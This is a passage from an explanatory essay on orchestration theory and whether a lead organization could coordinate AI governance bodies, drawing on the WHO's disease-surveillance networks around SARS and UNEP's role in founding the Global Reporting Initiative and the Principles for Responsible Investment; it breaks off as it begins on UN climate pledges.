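# Orchestration by a lead organization in global AI governance

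## How an organization can steer others without commanding them

Orchestration is a way of governing in which an organization with little authority of its own works through other organizations, which join voluntarily, and steers them with support, guidance and recognition. International bodies often govern this way because they can seldom order governments or companies to do anything. They look for organizations that want roughly the same thing and are better placed to bring it about.

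The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence because many organizations already help govern it, and nobody is in charge of them. National AI institutes, whether their names include "safety", "security" or "standards", are government-backed bodies that test and study advanced AI. Standards bodies write technical standards by agreement among their members. Those that do this for AI include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, a UN agency) and the IEEE, an engineers' association. The UN's own forums and groups of richer countries are also involved. Political scientists call this a regime complex, a set of overlapping international institutions on one issue with no single authority above them.

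Governments that dislike this situation could build one central agency, leave the existing bodies alone and hope they organize themselves, or back a lead organization to coordinate those bodies without replacing them.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of other international regimes to compare centralised and fragmented governance. Central bodies have more political influence. Environmental negotiators, for example, were so wary of conflicting with the World Trade Organization's rules that they kept trade measures out of their treaties. A single body is also cheaper to run and to attend, which matters to poor states and campaign groups. Fragmented regimes can undermine their own goals, as when the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged substitute chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. But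 central bodies are slow to build (the Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force), hard to change afterwards, and easier to capture, since lobbyists have only one body to influence. They also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Two considerations could favour either approach: how well policies fit together, and "forum shopping", in which states take an issue to whichever body suits them. Cihon and colleagues worried most about a central body that neither works nor collapses, because it can block better efforts. Before any move to centralise, they advised monitoring conflict (whether the bodies' rules contradict each other), coordination (whether the bodies take steps to complement each other) and what they called catalyst (whether anyone moves to fill the gaps). Their account of AI institutions predates the national AI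 institutes, but the trade-offs still apply.

A lead organization is meant to provide some of the coordination without the brittleness. Whether that is realistic depends on how it gets others to follow when they are free not to.

### Finding, enlisting and steering an intermediary

The standard account comes from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl. *Orchestration* (2015), the opening chapter of a book they edited, sorts ways of governing by whether the governor deals with people directly or through someone else, and whether it has hard control or only soft influence. Hierarchy is direct and hard, as in ordinary law and enforcement, while collaboration is direct and soft, and delegation is indirect and hard. Orchestration is indirect and soft, so it looks like the weakest of the four, and their project began with the question of how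 international organizations get anything done with it.

A lead organization (the theory's "orchestrator") enlists an intermediary to influence a target, whose behaviour it ultimately wants to change. For AI, the targets would be developers or states. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) sets out how the relationship forms. In a hypothetical case, a lead organization wants AI developers to check, before releasing a model, whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

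The lead organization cannot command anyone's help, so it first looks for a third party that shares enough of its goal to help voluntarily. A national AI institute that has been pressing developers for such checks would be suitable. Good staff would not make an institute suitable if it thought the checks were a waste of time.

The lead organization then enlists the institute by offering support. Material support is money, staff, data or facilities, which here might be a shared bank of test questions or time on expensive computers. Ideational support is guidance, formal approval or political endorsement. For some intermediaries, this is worth more than money. A large developer, for example, may ignore a small country's institute until an international body has publicly approved its methods. Both kinds of support strengthen the intermediary and give the lead organization something it can withhold.

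Because the lead organization cannot command the institutes, it attaches conditions to its support. For example, it might endorse only those that publish how they test. It also tries to shape how the institutes define the problem and what they work on first. Abbott and colleagues describe the resulting leverage as modest and use the word "nudge" for what the lead organization does with it. If an institute remains unconvinced or pursues its own goals, the lead organization can do little more than stop helping.

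A practical guide from Global Solution Networks (2014) groups the techniques for steering others under initiating, supporting and shaping. Initiating is worth including because a lead organization sometimes finds nobody to work through, and may then have to help start a network.

### Why delegation is different

Most academic writing on indirect government assumes delegation, in which a grantor gives an agent conditional authority. The grantor writes a contract, pays the agent, monitors its work and punishes it for slacking. As a last resort, the grantor can withdraw the authority. Because it has these controls, it can choose agents for their skill and worry less about their motives.

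This can result in an agent that is able to do the job but does not do it. From the 1980s, many towns hired private firms to run services such as the water supply, under contracts that specified price, quality and maintenance. Many of the firms skimped on maintenance anyway, and many towns took the services back.

A lead organization has to choose intermediaries by motive, so it may have to accept one that is willing but incapable. Abbott and colleagues give the example of postwar Kosovo, where foreign donors wanted ethnic reconciliation. The local groups keenest to help were multi-ethnic and multilingual, run by women, young intellectuals and others untainted by the hatreds of the war. All sides despised them for these traits. The donors could have made the groups more popular by encouraging them to take sides, but that would have defeated the goal of reconciliation.

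Abbott and colleagues treat delegation and orchestration as the ends of a continuum, because in practice the two overlap. A relationship's place on it depends on whether the governor can withdraw authority with consequences it is prepared to accept. Governments rarely cancel weapons contracts, however late and over budget, because changing supplier is expensive and embarrassing, so they end up coaxing contractors to whom they have formally delegated the work. A government that has made its central bank independent is in much the same position over interest rates. Orchestration can also resemble delegation. A trade association that owes part of its standing to the state has more to fear from the state than its private status would suggest.

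To tell which kind of relationship, say, a UN office and a national AI institute have, one needs to know what would happen if the institute refused a request from the office. The legal form of their agreement is not enough to determine this.

### When governors choose it

The most obvious reason to orchestrate is weakness. International organizations have large tasks, narrow treaty mandates, small budgets and member states that monitor them closely. They often cannot grant anyone authority because they have little themselves.

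Veto players, meaning anyone whose consent a decision needs, give an organization another reason to work through willing partners rather than seek formal authority. A formal grant of authority attracts their attention and often requires their approval in advance. American presidents, for example, have difficulty getting treaties through the Senate. An informal arrangement is less conspicuous and may already be running by the time objectors notice it.

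The supply of third parties also matters. When there are many, both delegation and orchestration work, because a governor can replace a lazy agent or look for a like-minded intermediary. Scarcity weakens both, but it weakens delegation more, because a governor cannot credibly threaten to replace an agent if nobody else can do the work. The governor then has to rely on persuasion. Few organizations can competently test the most advanced AI systems, so persuasion is likely to be the norm there, even where governments have signed firmer agreements.

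Some tasks need an intermediary that is visibly independent. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, are acceptable on site only if nobody thinks they serve a particular state. Expertise and creativity also tend to suffer under tight control. An international organization that wants to act outside its mandate has to work through others, almost by definition.

Low salience is the condition for orchestration that fits AI worst. Abbott and colleagues expect governors to use hard control for the things they care about most and leave the rest to volunteers, which nearly always takes fewer resources. If governments come to see advanced AI as central to their security, then by this reasoning they will not want to leave it to a lead organization with no powers. But they may not agree on a stronger body either, in which case orchestration would be the remaining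 option.

According to the theory, orchestration is unlikely to work for tasks that expose intermediaries to a serious risk of large losses, whatever the other conditions. Intermediaries are volunteers, and volunteers seldom accept such a risk on somebody else's behalf. The Italian states of the Renaissance hired military contractors, the condottieri, but could not force them into a dangerous battle or prevent them from switching sides during one. When early modern rulers relied on unpaid local notables to collect taxes, the notables did not tax themselves, which reduced revenue and made everyone else resent paying. In both cases the remedy was to use paid officials under hard control.

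In AI governance, a national institute might have to publish findings that damage its own country's leading developer, or a standards body might have to adopt a rule that would burden its members heavily. Support and recognition seem like little compensation for either.

### What the wider research adds

*International Organizations as Orchestrators* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015), the book behind the theory, covers cases from trade, finance, health, labour and the environment and tests six hypotheses. An organization should orchestrate more when it lacks the capacity to govern in other ways, when suitable intermediaries are available, when it is focal (meaning that others accept it as the natural leader on an issue), and when its internal culture rewards initiative. For international organizations in particular, orchestration should also be more likely when member states disagree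 over goals, either among themselves or with the organization, and when their oversight of it is weak.

The case studies broadly confirmed the hypotheses and found orchestration nearly everywhere the contributors looked. They also found that states often welcome orchestration because it gets some governing done without creating a strong institution, which the editors present as a new insight. Its popularity may therefore not reflect its effectiveness. The closing chapter, *Orchestrating global governance* (2015), describes the hypotheses as concerning the conditions under which organizations are likely to orchestrate, and an organization can meet all of those conditions and still achieve very little. Any evidence in the book that a lead organization would work for AI has to come from the individual cases.

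*The Governor's Dilemma* (2020), by the same four scholars, broadens the theory to cover the tradeoff between competence and control. A governor needs capable intermediaries, but the more capable they are, the more it depends on them and the less it can make them do. Controlling them tightly tends to damage the competence it wanted. Delegation and orchestration are two of four responses to this dilemma. The other two are trusteeship, where the governor grants authority and gives up control over its use, as with a constitutional court, and co-optation, where it uses the authority of an intermediary that already has it and keeps that intermediary under hard control.

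An episode in the earlier article by Abbott and colleagues shows how the dilemma develops over time. After the European single market opened in 1992, governments helped their domestic banks merge and expand abroad to keep foreigners from buying them. The policy worked, but as the banks grew they came to depend less on their home markets, and two decades later many of them lobbied for European instead of national supervision. A lead organization that succeeds in building up its intermediaries should expect something similar, because a well-funded national AI institute that everyone consults will need the lead organization less each year.

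### The WHO and rumours of disease

The World Health Organization (WHO) is a good example, partly because its own staff published dated accounts of what they did. Until governments revised them in 2005, the International Health Regulations, the main international law on the spread of disease, covered cholera, plague and yellow fever. *Emerging Trends in International Law Concerning Global Infectious Disease Control*, a legal analysis from March 2003, pointed out that the regulations authorized the WHO to use only information that member states provided. The WHO therefore depended on reports from governments, which had reasons to keep quiet about an epidemic because the news disrupts travel and trade.

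The internet gave the WHO another way to learn of outbreaks. In early 1997 the WHO began a process it called outbreak verification. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) describes the process from the inside. The main source of raw reports was the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which Canada's health department had built to scan about 600 news wires, newspapers and journals. Email discussion groups such as ProMED supplied more. The WHO's team picked out events that might matter internationally and wrote to its regional offices, which asked the country's health authorities whether the story was true. The team could also check with organizations in the field, such as the Red Cross. While checking continued, a confidential weekly list went to about 800 subscribers. The public website carried only officially confirmed outbreaks.

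In the theory's terms, the WHO was the lead organization, GPHIN and the discussion groups were intermediaries, and governments were the target, since the purpose was to get them to acknowledge and deal with outbreaks. The WHO could not give orders to ProMED's contributors. The support it could offer was mostly ideational, in that a rumour became much more useful once the WHO had checked it. The material help that Grein and colleagues list, such as supplies, field teams and transport for laboratory samples, went to the affected countries.

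Between July 1997 and July 1999, the team circulated reports of 246 outbreaks. Unofficial sources supplied the first report in 71% of cases and official sources in 29%. Only two of the 246 proved unfounded, so the team's screening seems to have worked. GPHIN alone was first to pick up 56% of the 578 outbreaks that the WHO verified between July 1998 and August 2001, according to *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*. In 2000, the WHO formalized the wider arrangement as the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), which brought in laboratories and response teams as well as sources of information.

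Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) was a new form of pneumonia. GPHIN detected reports of an unusual respiratory illness in Guangdong, in southern China, as early as 27 November 2002. Two WHO officials, Heymann and Rodier (2004), describe the WHO's response in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS*. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 5 December and again on 11 December. They sent a detailed reply on 12 December, reporting that laboratories had examined 23 influenza samples, that all but one were of an ordinary type, and that the number of cases was normal for the season. The WHO found this reassuring.

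The reply may well have been accurate but incomplete. Later investigation suggests that Guangdong had two outbreaks at once, one of influenza and one that now looks like the first wave of SARS. The intermediary had done its job and the WHO, as lead organization, had followed up twice, but the process stalled because the WHO had no power to verify the government's answer. Two months later, on 10 February 2003, the WHO's Beijing office received an email about a disease said to have killed more than 100 people. The next day China officially reported 300 cases and five deaths.

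The effort moved much faster from March. The WHO issued global alerts on 12 and 15 March, and in the second it named the disease and gave doctors a definition they could use. GOARN linked leading laboratory scientists, clinicians and epidemiologists in electronic networks, and the WHO put their findings on what caused the disease and how it spread straight into its guidance for hospitals. The disease reached 27 countries before the WHO declared it contained on 5 July.

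Only part of this was orchestration, namely the gathering of reports and the mobilizing of scientists. The WHO reached health workers, airports and passengers without intermediaries when it issued alerts, hospital guidance and advice to avoid certain destinations. Containment also required intense control efforts on the ground, so the WHO's networks were only partly responsible for it.

Abbott and colleagues use the episode to illustrate how orchestration bypasses veto players. They write that some states wanted to keep a monopoly on reporting outbreaks, but that by the time these states noticed the new networks, success against SARS had made the networks hard to oppose. The dates fit this account only loosely. Grein and colleagues had described the system in a public journal in 2000, and national health authorities were on the mailing list from early on. The health ministers of the WHO's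 192 member countries endorsed the system's methods in May 2003, some weeks before SARS was contained. Most governments seem to have known about the arrangement and tolerated it, which is closer to the book's own finding that states often welcome orchestration.

Hanrieder (2015), in *WHO orchestrates?*, argues that the WHO was able to do this because of its focality, meaning that others accepted it as the natural leader. She supports this by comparing two fields. In disease surveillance the WHO was focal, so each new organization that entered the field became a potential ally. In technical assistance to health systems it was not, and the arrival of new organizations frustrated its attempts to lead. States used the alternatives to tighten their control over the WHO, through contracts tied to single projects. Because both cases involve the same organization, the comparison rules out many other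 explanations, but not all of them. Aid costs far more than information, and donors who pay for a project usually want a say in it, whichever organization is focal.

### How it goes wrong

The failure that theorists worry about most comes from choosing intermediaries for their motives. If the willing ones have nothing useful to contribute, the arrangement can produce visible activity without governing anything. When the UN is the lead organization, this is called bluewashing, after the colour of its flag, because association with the UN gives the appearance of governance where little is done. Some critics have made this complaint about voluntary climate pledges, and there is now evidence on those pledges to test it against.

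Intermediaries can also lose interest. They may leave openly, but more often they probably keep attending meetings and make only token efforts, which is harder to notice. Abbott and colleagues call the result "multi-actor handholding".

Even capable and committed intermediaries can be overwhelmed. When the new coronavirus spread in early 2020, informal sources again proved useful by detecting cases beyond the city where the outbreak began. But *SARS to novel coronavirus*, written that February, reported that ProMED was having increasing difficulty absorbing the volume of information, and that means of checking it were lacking. Scanning for signals had become easier, but people still had to verify them. A lead organization for AI that collected incident reports from a dozen national institutes could soon face the same problem.

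The WHO's failure in December 2002 had a different cause. The intermediaries were willing and able, and the WHO was focal, but it had no way to get the full facts when a target gave an incomplete answer. Better intermediaries would not have helped much. This is probably the most relevant of these failures for AI, where the facts that matter are often inside a company.

### Whether it is legitimate

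People who think legitimacy comes from elections have a reason to dislike orchestration. Under delegation, voters choose a government, which controls an agent and can revoke its authority. But a lead organization does not control its intermediary, so neither does anyone the voters chose. Orchestration may also tempt the organization to pursue aims its members never gave it.

Something like that happened at the WHO. One of its directors said the alert network operated within the framework of the health regulations. *Emerging Trends in International Law* rejected this because the network drew on nongovernmental sources, which the regulations did not allow for. A post on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog describes the WHO's conduct during SARS as "exceptional self-empowerment" that then served as a precedent for new rules.

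Abbott and colleagues reply that the accountability delegation provides is often fictitious, particularly when the chain is long. That is a fair reason to expect less of delegation, but it does little to improve orchestration. Their case is stronger under two other views of legitimacy. If the main danger is unchecked power, an arrangement in which everyone depends on everyone else has some merit. And if decisions gain legitimacy from open argument, it helps that a lead organization, which cannot command its partners, has to give them reasons. Both points weaken when one party funds the others, because an institute that depends on the lead organization for its data and computers is not in a good position to argue with it.

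The WHO got its endorsement in May 2003, and formal authority followed. *Global Public Health Security* explains that the health regulations of 2005 allow it to consult unofficial reports. Approval after the event is better than none, but it is a weak check, because ministers were judging an effort that seemed to be working. No one knows how they would have judged a false alarm that had ruined a country's tourist season.

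In AI governance, the electoral objection is probably weaker against national institutes than against standards bodies. National institutes answer to their own governments whatever a lead organization asks of them, while standards bodies answer to their members.

### Compared with what?

Abbott and colleagues argue that where delegation is not viable, orchestration should be compared with no governance at all, and that by this standard even fairly ineffective orchestration may be the best option available. If they are right, almost any lead organization for AI is worth having as long as governments will not agree to something stronger.

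The condition about delegation seems to hold in the WHO's case. Benvenisti (2020) argues that states designed the organization to coordinate them, not to secure their cooperation in a crisis. The 2005 regulations gave the WHO a legal right to consider reports from unofficial sources, but Benvenisti argues that states passed up the chance to build on its approach to SARS because they refused to bind themselves on what should happen after such reports.

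But official sources would have reported some outbreaks without the WHO's efforts. They were the first to report 29% of the outbreaks in the early figures, and they would presumably have reported some of the others in time. Unofficial sources were also not dramatically faster. In the data of Grein and colleagues, the median delay between the start of an outbreak and the first report was 18 days, and it was similar for both kinds of source. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* covers a longer period and finds that nongovernmental sources made outbreaks public about ten days earlier on average between 1996 and 2006. That difference was not statistically significant, which the paper suggests is probably because the sample was too small.

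The intermediaries did not depend on the WHO to exist either. Canada had built GPHIN, and ProMED's subscribers would have kept writing to each other. Without the WHO, there would still have been official reporting and many rumours, but nobody with the standing to ask a health ministry whether a rumour was true and the means to tell everyone else the answer. That role was valuable, and 70% of the subscribers who answered a survey named the WHO's list as their first source of information about a particular event. Still, the WHO contributed much less than the difference between having governance and having none.

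Cihon and colleagues also warn that an ineffective central body can block a better one. A weak lead organization takes up attention, staff and political goodwill, and it gives governments a reason to say that the problem is being handled. Any assessment of a lead organization should therefore consider what might have developed in its place, though that is hard to know. AI institutes and standards bodies already cooperate to some extent without a leader, so a lead organization for AI has to improve on that loose cooperation.

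### Five questions for any lead organization

The theory and the WHO's experience mainly provide a set of things to check about an organization, whether it already exists or has only been proposed.

1. Is the lead organization focal? The WHO was in disease surveillance and was not in technical assistance, and its fortunes differed accordingly. The UN Environment Programme has had to work with low focality in some of its efforts. An organization that has rivals for the role will find that intermediaries can take their cooperation elsewhere.

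2. Are there intermediaries both willing and able? Lead organizations tend to find willingness first. The groups in Kosovo had any amount of it. For AI, ability means technical staff and access to the systems in question, and also some standing with developers or governments.

3. What support can the lead organization give? It may have money, staff, data or facilities to offer, or only guidance and approval. Approval can be enough, as it largely was for the WHO's informal sources, provided that the targets care whose approval it is.

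4. Can it withhold that support? Conditions mean nothing if the lead organization cannot afford to enforce them. It may need its best intermediary more than the intermediary needs it, or its members may insist that it endorse everyone who turns up.

5. Does the task ask intermediaries to bear serious losses? Sharing test methods costs a national institute rather little. Announcing that a domestic company's most valuable product is unsafe could cost it its budget, and for a task like that the theory points to delegation, with paid agents and real penalties.

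## The UN Environment Programme

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) was the standard example when political scientists first wrote about orchestration. Its mandate is very broad, but it has little discretionary money and no power to compel anyone. Even so, it helped start two of the most widely used voluntary schemes in international business. It has had much less success coordinating environmental treaties.

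### What governments gave it

The UN General Assembly created UNEP in December 1972, six months after a conference in Stockholm made the environment a subject of diplomacy. UNEP's tasks were to review the state of the world's environment, encourage governments to cooperate, and coordinate the environmental work of the rest of the UN.

The UN General Assembly made UNEP a programme, not a specialized agency. An agency such as the WHO has its own founding treaty, members and mandatory dues. UNEP is a subsidiary of the General Assembly and has none of these. A council of 58 elected states supervised it for its first four decades, and every UN member got a seat only after 2012. UNEP also had no authority over the agencies it had to coordinate, many of which were older and richer and had their headquarters in Europe or North America. UNEP's headquarters in Nairobi was the UN's first in a developing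 country, which mattered a great deal to poorer states but put UNEP far from the people it had to persuade.

Most of UNEP's money comes from voluntary contributions. Its core account, the Environment Fund, dates from 1973 and takes contributions from member states, according to Third World Network, a campaign group that follows UN negotiations. UNEP suggests a share for each country, and each country decides whether to pay. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), 106 of the UN's 193 member states contributed in 2025. In its annual report for 2025, UNEP describes this as a strong performance, with a record number of countries paying their full share. UNEP also credits the fund with supporting nearly $3.3 billion of policies and programmes worldwide, but that figure is not UNEP's income.

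A bigger problem for UNEP as a lead organization is that it can direct little of its income. At a 2025 meeting that Third World Network covered, Indonesia pointed out that core and other flexible funding made up only around 16% of UNEP's total income, against a UN target of 30%. The rest comes with conditions on its use, so UNEP cannot simply move it to a promising intermediary.

UNEP is weakest in its relations with the environmental treaties. It has helped governments negotiate many of them and hosts the secretariats of several, and it counts this work among its main contributions. But the states that joined each treaty meet separately, make their own decisions and have their own staff. Cihon and colleagues point out that nothing requires the treaty bodies to cede responsibility to UNEP when they overlap or compete.

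### The case for working through private schemes

In *International regulation without international government*, Abbott and Snidal (2010) argued that international organizations could achieve more by supporting and shaping the many schemes that companies, campaign groups and investors had already set up. These schemes set voluntary rules for business on the environment, labour and human rights. Abbott and Snidal objected to the usual recommendation for an ineffective international organization, which is stronger treaties and better ways of settling disputes between states, because it prescribes more of what has just failed. They drew many of their examples from UNEP.

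The schemes needed some shaping because nobody had planned them as a whole. Abbott (2012), in *Engaging the public and the private in global sustainability governance*, describes how they cluster in consumer industries, where well-known brands fear for their reputations, and neglect others. Many certify carbon offsets, while few help people adapt to a warmer climate. Small farmers bear the cost of complying with several overlapping standards, and companies can choose whichever scheme suits them. An organization that backed the better schemes and helped start the missing ones could correct some of this without asking states for new powers. Abbott and Snidal called the shortage of such efforts an "orchestration deficit".

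Standards for pollution or working conditions are harder to sustain than most technical standards. Once a standard for a plug or a file format exists, companies gain from following it because others do. With pollution or working conditions, a company may do best when its competitors follow the standard and it does not, so a scheme with many members may still not be working. *Strengthening international regulation through transnational new governance* (2009), an earlier article by Abbott and Snidal, deals only with standards that companies have this kind of incentive to break.

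The 2009 article also distinguishes directive from facilitative orchestration. As Henriksen and Ponte (2018) summarize the distinction in *Public Orchestration, Social Networks, and Transnational Environmental Governance*, directive orchestration relies on state authority and draws private schemes into the state's rules, for example by making transparency or a code of conduct compulsory. The EU has done something like this by accepting certificates from the Forest Stewardship Council, a private body, as evidence that a company has taken care to avoid illegal timber. Facilitative orchestration uses softer means, such as money, technical help and endorsement, to start or improve schemes.

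Abbott and Snidal wanted more directive and facilitative orchestration, but "especially" the facilitative kind. UNEP can do little except facilitate, because it has no binding rules for business into which it could incorporate a private scheme. Since 2015, when the theory took its current form, "orchestration" has referred only to the soft methods.

### The Global Reporting Initiative

In the 1990s, UNEP tried to persuade companies to report on their environmental and social performance, and it worked on standards to make the reports comparable. It approached the companies directly but, according to Global Solution Networks, made only limited progress. Two American non-profits shared its interest in the problem. They were CERES, a coalition of investors and environmental groups, and the Tellus Institute, a research organization. Together with UNEP, they brought in companies, campaigners and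 others to form the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which says it began in Boston in 1997. UNEP co-founded GRI but should not be credited with inventing it.

UNEP mostly contributed practical help and prestige. It provided administrative support in the early years and helped persuade the Dutch government to host the secretariat. UNEP also publicly endorsed GRI, urged governments to support it and named it a "collaborating center". The UN held GRI's launch event at the General Assembly, and the 2002 world summit on sustainable development and the G8 group of rich countries also endorsed it. UNEP and other international organizations gave money too, in sums Abbott describes as modest.

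In 2002, GRI became an independent organization based in Amsterdam. Its governing and advisory bodies include people from business, campaign groups, investors and labour. By 2014, more than 1,800 companies were using its guidelines. Global Solution Networks credits the UN's support with making the guidelines the de facto world standard.

That is a real change in what companies publish, although some would surely have published something anyway. It is much less clear that GRI changed how companies behave. GRI mostly just writes the standard. Abbott and Snidal note that it does not monitor, certify or enforce the standard's use, and that no endorsement can make up for such gaps. Comparing companies that report with companies that do not would not be enough to show an effect, because companies with good figures have more reason to report.

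GRI probably could not have been much stricter at the start. A voluntary scheme has to attract the companies it is trying to influence, and Abbott argues that it will succeed only if it offers them enough in return, such as a better reputation or market access. Compulsion came later from the EU, which in 2014 required large companies to report on environmental and social matters and named GRI among the frameworks they could use. UNEP's most useful contribution may have been helping to create a framework that a body with legal authority could later adopt.

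### The Principles for Responsible Investment

UNEP already had contacts in finance, having worked with major banks before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, and later with insurers, to form what became the UNEP Finance Initiative. Between 2003 and 2005, the Finance Initiative and the UN Global Compact, the UN's voluntary programme for companies, worked with large investors to develop the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), which the UN launched in 2006. Signatories promise to take environmental, social and governance issues into account when they invest, raise these issues with the companies they own, and report on what they have done.

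UNEP could offer the PRI the UN's name, its own environmental expertise and the ability to bring people together. According to Global Solution Networks, it lacked access to businesses and influence over them, both of which large investors have. The PRI is now a separate organization in London, funded mainly by its signatories' fees. The Finance Initiative and the Global Compact remain its partners. By 2023, more than 5,000 institutions had signed.

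There is little evidence on what signing the PRI does. *From struggle in responsible investment to potential to improve global environmental governance* (Sievänen, Sumelius and colleagues, 2013) argues that the PRI can make responsible investment more accessible and encourage institutions to try it, but its framework is conceptual and exploratory. Villiers, in *The Role of Investor Networks in Transnational Corporate Governance*, thinks the PRI has had a positive influence but doubts that it can transform corporate governance unless citizens and experts who are not shareholders take part. Neither work shows that signatories moved their money, and the principles are loose enough that an investor can sign them and change little.

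The PRI is better evidence of how a weak organization manages to act at all. In *Governing where focality is low*, Van der Lugt and Dingwerth (2015) attribute much of this to two offices, UNEP's business division in Paris and the Finance Initiative's secretariat in Geneva. Both had entrepreneurial staff, and member states supervised their dealings with business only moderately. Those states also disagreed about whether to regulate companies by treaty, which made a voluntary scheme easier to pursue. Abbott makes a similar point about the Paris division's distance from Nairobi, but worries that staff with that much freedom may pursue their organization's interests instead of its mission.

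How much credit UNEP deserves depends on what would have happened without it. A rough comparison is the partnerships that the UN invited governments, companies and campaign groups to form around the 2002 summit. Nearly 350 registered. Researchers found that many did not address important gaps in governance, and that they matched the interests of donor countries and international organizations more closely than actual needs. Abbott says the partnerships received almost no support or steering, and he partly blames this for the poor result. That counts in favour of having a lead organization. However, scholars chose to write about GRI and the PRI because they grew. UNEP has founded many schemes, and it is one of six organizations that together were involved in 42 of the 53 orchestrated networks in the Global Solution Networks survey. GRI and the PRI are unlikely to be typical of UNEP's schemes.

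### The treaties and the hydrofluorocarbon problem

UNEP's record looks worse in the work it had a formal mandate to do. The 1987 Montreal Protocol committed governments to phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty encouraged manufacturers to replace many of them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), and they did. HFCs do not harm ozone but trap a great deal of heat. In 1997, the Kyoto Protocol on climate listed them among the gases that rich countries had to cut.

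Cihon and colleagues count this conflict against fragmented regimes. In 2009, small island states formally proposed amending the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs. Several large developing countries replied that HFCs were a matter for the climate treaty, and no one could rule on which treaty should handle them. Governments finally dealt with the conflict in October 2016, when they met in Kigali and amended the protocol to phase down HFCs over several decades.

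The episode is less damning than it first appears, because the main CFCs trap even more heat than the HFCs that commonly replaced them. The switch still helped the climate, and the harm was the delay in moving on to something better. A central environmental agency might not have been much faster, since the same governments would have sat on its board with the same disagreements about who should pay. But it could at least have put both treaties on one agenda.

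UNEP could not do so, even though it runs the ozone treaty's secretariat. Hosting a body's staff evidently gives an organization very little control over the body's decisions. An organization could easily offer a group of national AI institutes an office and some staff, but that alone would probably not coordinate them.

### Weak by choice?

Governments have had many chances to make UNEP stronger. *Whither MEAs?* recounts that the EU's environment ministers considered a World Environment Organization in October 2000 and passed a resolution that recognized the complexity of the issue but did not call for one. Ministers began another round of talks in 2009, and by 2011 they had three options: enhance UNEP, create a specialized agency, or streamline the existing bodies. Participants at a meeting in Indonesia that July noted growing interest in turning UNEP into an agency. At the Rio+20 conference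 in 2012, governments kept UNEP as a programme and gave it universal membership. Arthur Dahl, a retired senior UNEP official, was still arguing for a new agency in 2021, as the title of *Towards a Global Environment Agency* indicates.

After so many refusals, the weakness is unlikely to be an oversight. States also have motives for it. Abbott notes that private schemes can bypass a government's control over what happens inside its borders, and that support from an international body increases the pressure. He expects states to accept this more readily than direct regulation. Abbott and colleagues likewise find that states often welcome orchestration.

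But this explains UNEP's lack of authority better than its lack of money. Governments agreed with the UN on a 30% target for flexible funding, and UNEP receives about half of that. Governments that wanted a small but effective organization would presumably have paid for one. When UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, presented the results for 2025, she described environmental cooperation as under financial and political pressure (Radio Generation, 2026). Few governments can have wanted two of their own treaties to conflict, either.

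Disagreement among states probably explains much of this. They were too divided to agree on a strong body, and the same divisions left UNEP's staff free to experiment. So UNEP's weak powers are best seen as a deliberate choice, and its funding and coordination of treaties as failures. If that is right, UNEP is a poor precedent for an AI proposal that depends on governments later strengthening a weak body.

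### The five questions

Scholars disagree about whether UNEP was focal. Global Solution Networks says it was in the case of the PRI, while Van der Lugt and Dingwerth say its focality there was low and that it used orchestration to compensate. Both can be right, because UNEP was a recognized leader on the environment but a newcomer in investment. Low focality is a handicap, though. In 2009, the British government set up a well-funded scheme to approve carbon offsets, but industry bodies already led that field, and the scheme excluded some of the dominant private standards. It closed after two years. UNEP did better by inviting the leading investors to write the principles.

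UNEP had to help create two of its intermediaries, GRI and the PRI. This let it influence their membership and purpose from the start, when an organization without authority can do the most. A lead organization for AI would seldom have that chance, because the national institutes and standards bodies already exist and answer to others. GRI could write a good standard but had no way to check whether companies met it.

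UNEP supported both schemes mainly by endorsing them, making introductions and helping in the early years. This was enough to launch them, and both grew despite UNEP's shortage of money.

UNEP could not easily take back its support. Once GRI had a home, a board and the backing of the G8, UNEP's disapproval would have done it little harm, and the PRI has income from its signatories' fees. The threat of withholding approval works best when several schemes are competing for it. Abbott therefore recommends endorsing every scheme that meets published criteria, and he criticizes the many UN agencies that endorse only the Global Compact. Singling out GRI usefully gave companies one standard to follow, but it left UNEP with no comparable rival to favour if it became dissatisfied with GRI.

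Neither scheme required its intermediary to take a serious loss. GRI did not have to accuse companies of anything, and the PRI did not have to tell its members what to sell. But coordinating treaties required some governments and officials to make concessions, and UNEP had nothing to offer them in return. Henriksen and Ponte, who studied efforts to promote aviation biofuels, conclude that orchestration is more likely to succeed when regulation, or a credible threat of it, backs up incentives. UNEP could not threaten regulation itself, so its schemes depended on governments to do so.

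## The UN climate secretariat and voluntary climate pledges

Climate pledges are better evidence than GRI and the PRI of how orchestration usually turns out. Since 2014, the UN has encouraged hundreds of joint schemes among cities, companies, investors and governments. Researchers have tracked the failures as well as the successes, and many of the schemes have produced little or nothing.

The secretariat in Bonn serves the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty whose members meet each year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). *The Evolution of International Environmental Bureaucracies* (2024) reports that the secretariat had about 500 staff and a yearly budget of about $90 million in 2017. For most of its history, the secretariat organized negotiations and had little political influence, a position one scholar called "making a living in a straitjacket".

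### From running negotiations to collecting pledges

After the 2009 conference in Copenhagen failed to produce a new treaty, the secretariat began looking for allies outside national governments. In 2011 it started Momentum for Change, which publicized promising climate projects and later gave them awards. The secretariat's mandate would not have covered the cost, so a team under its head, Christiana Figueres, sought money from the Gates Foundation and other outside organizations. This left governments with no official grounds to object. They eventually welcomed the scheme, which surprised some of the people who ran it.

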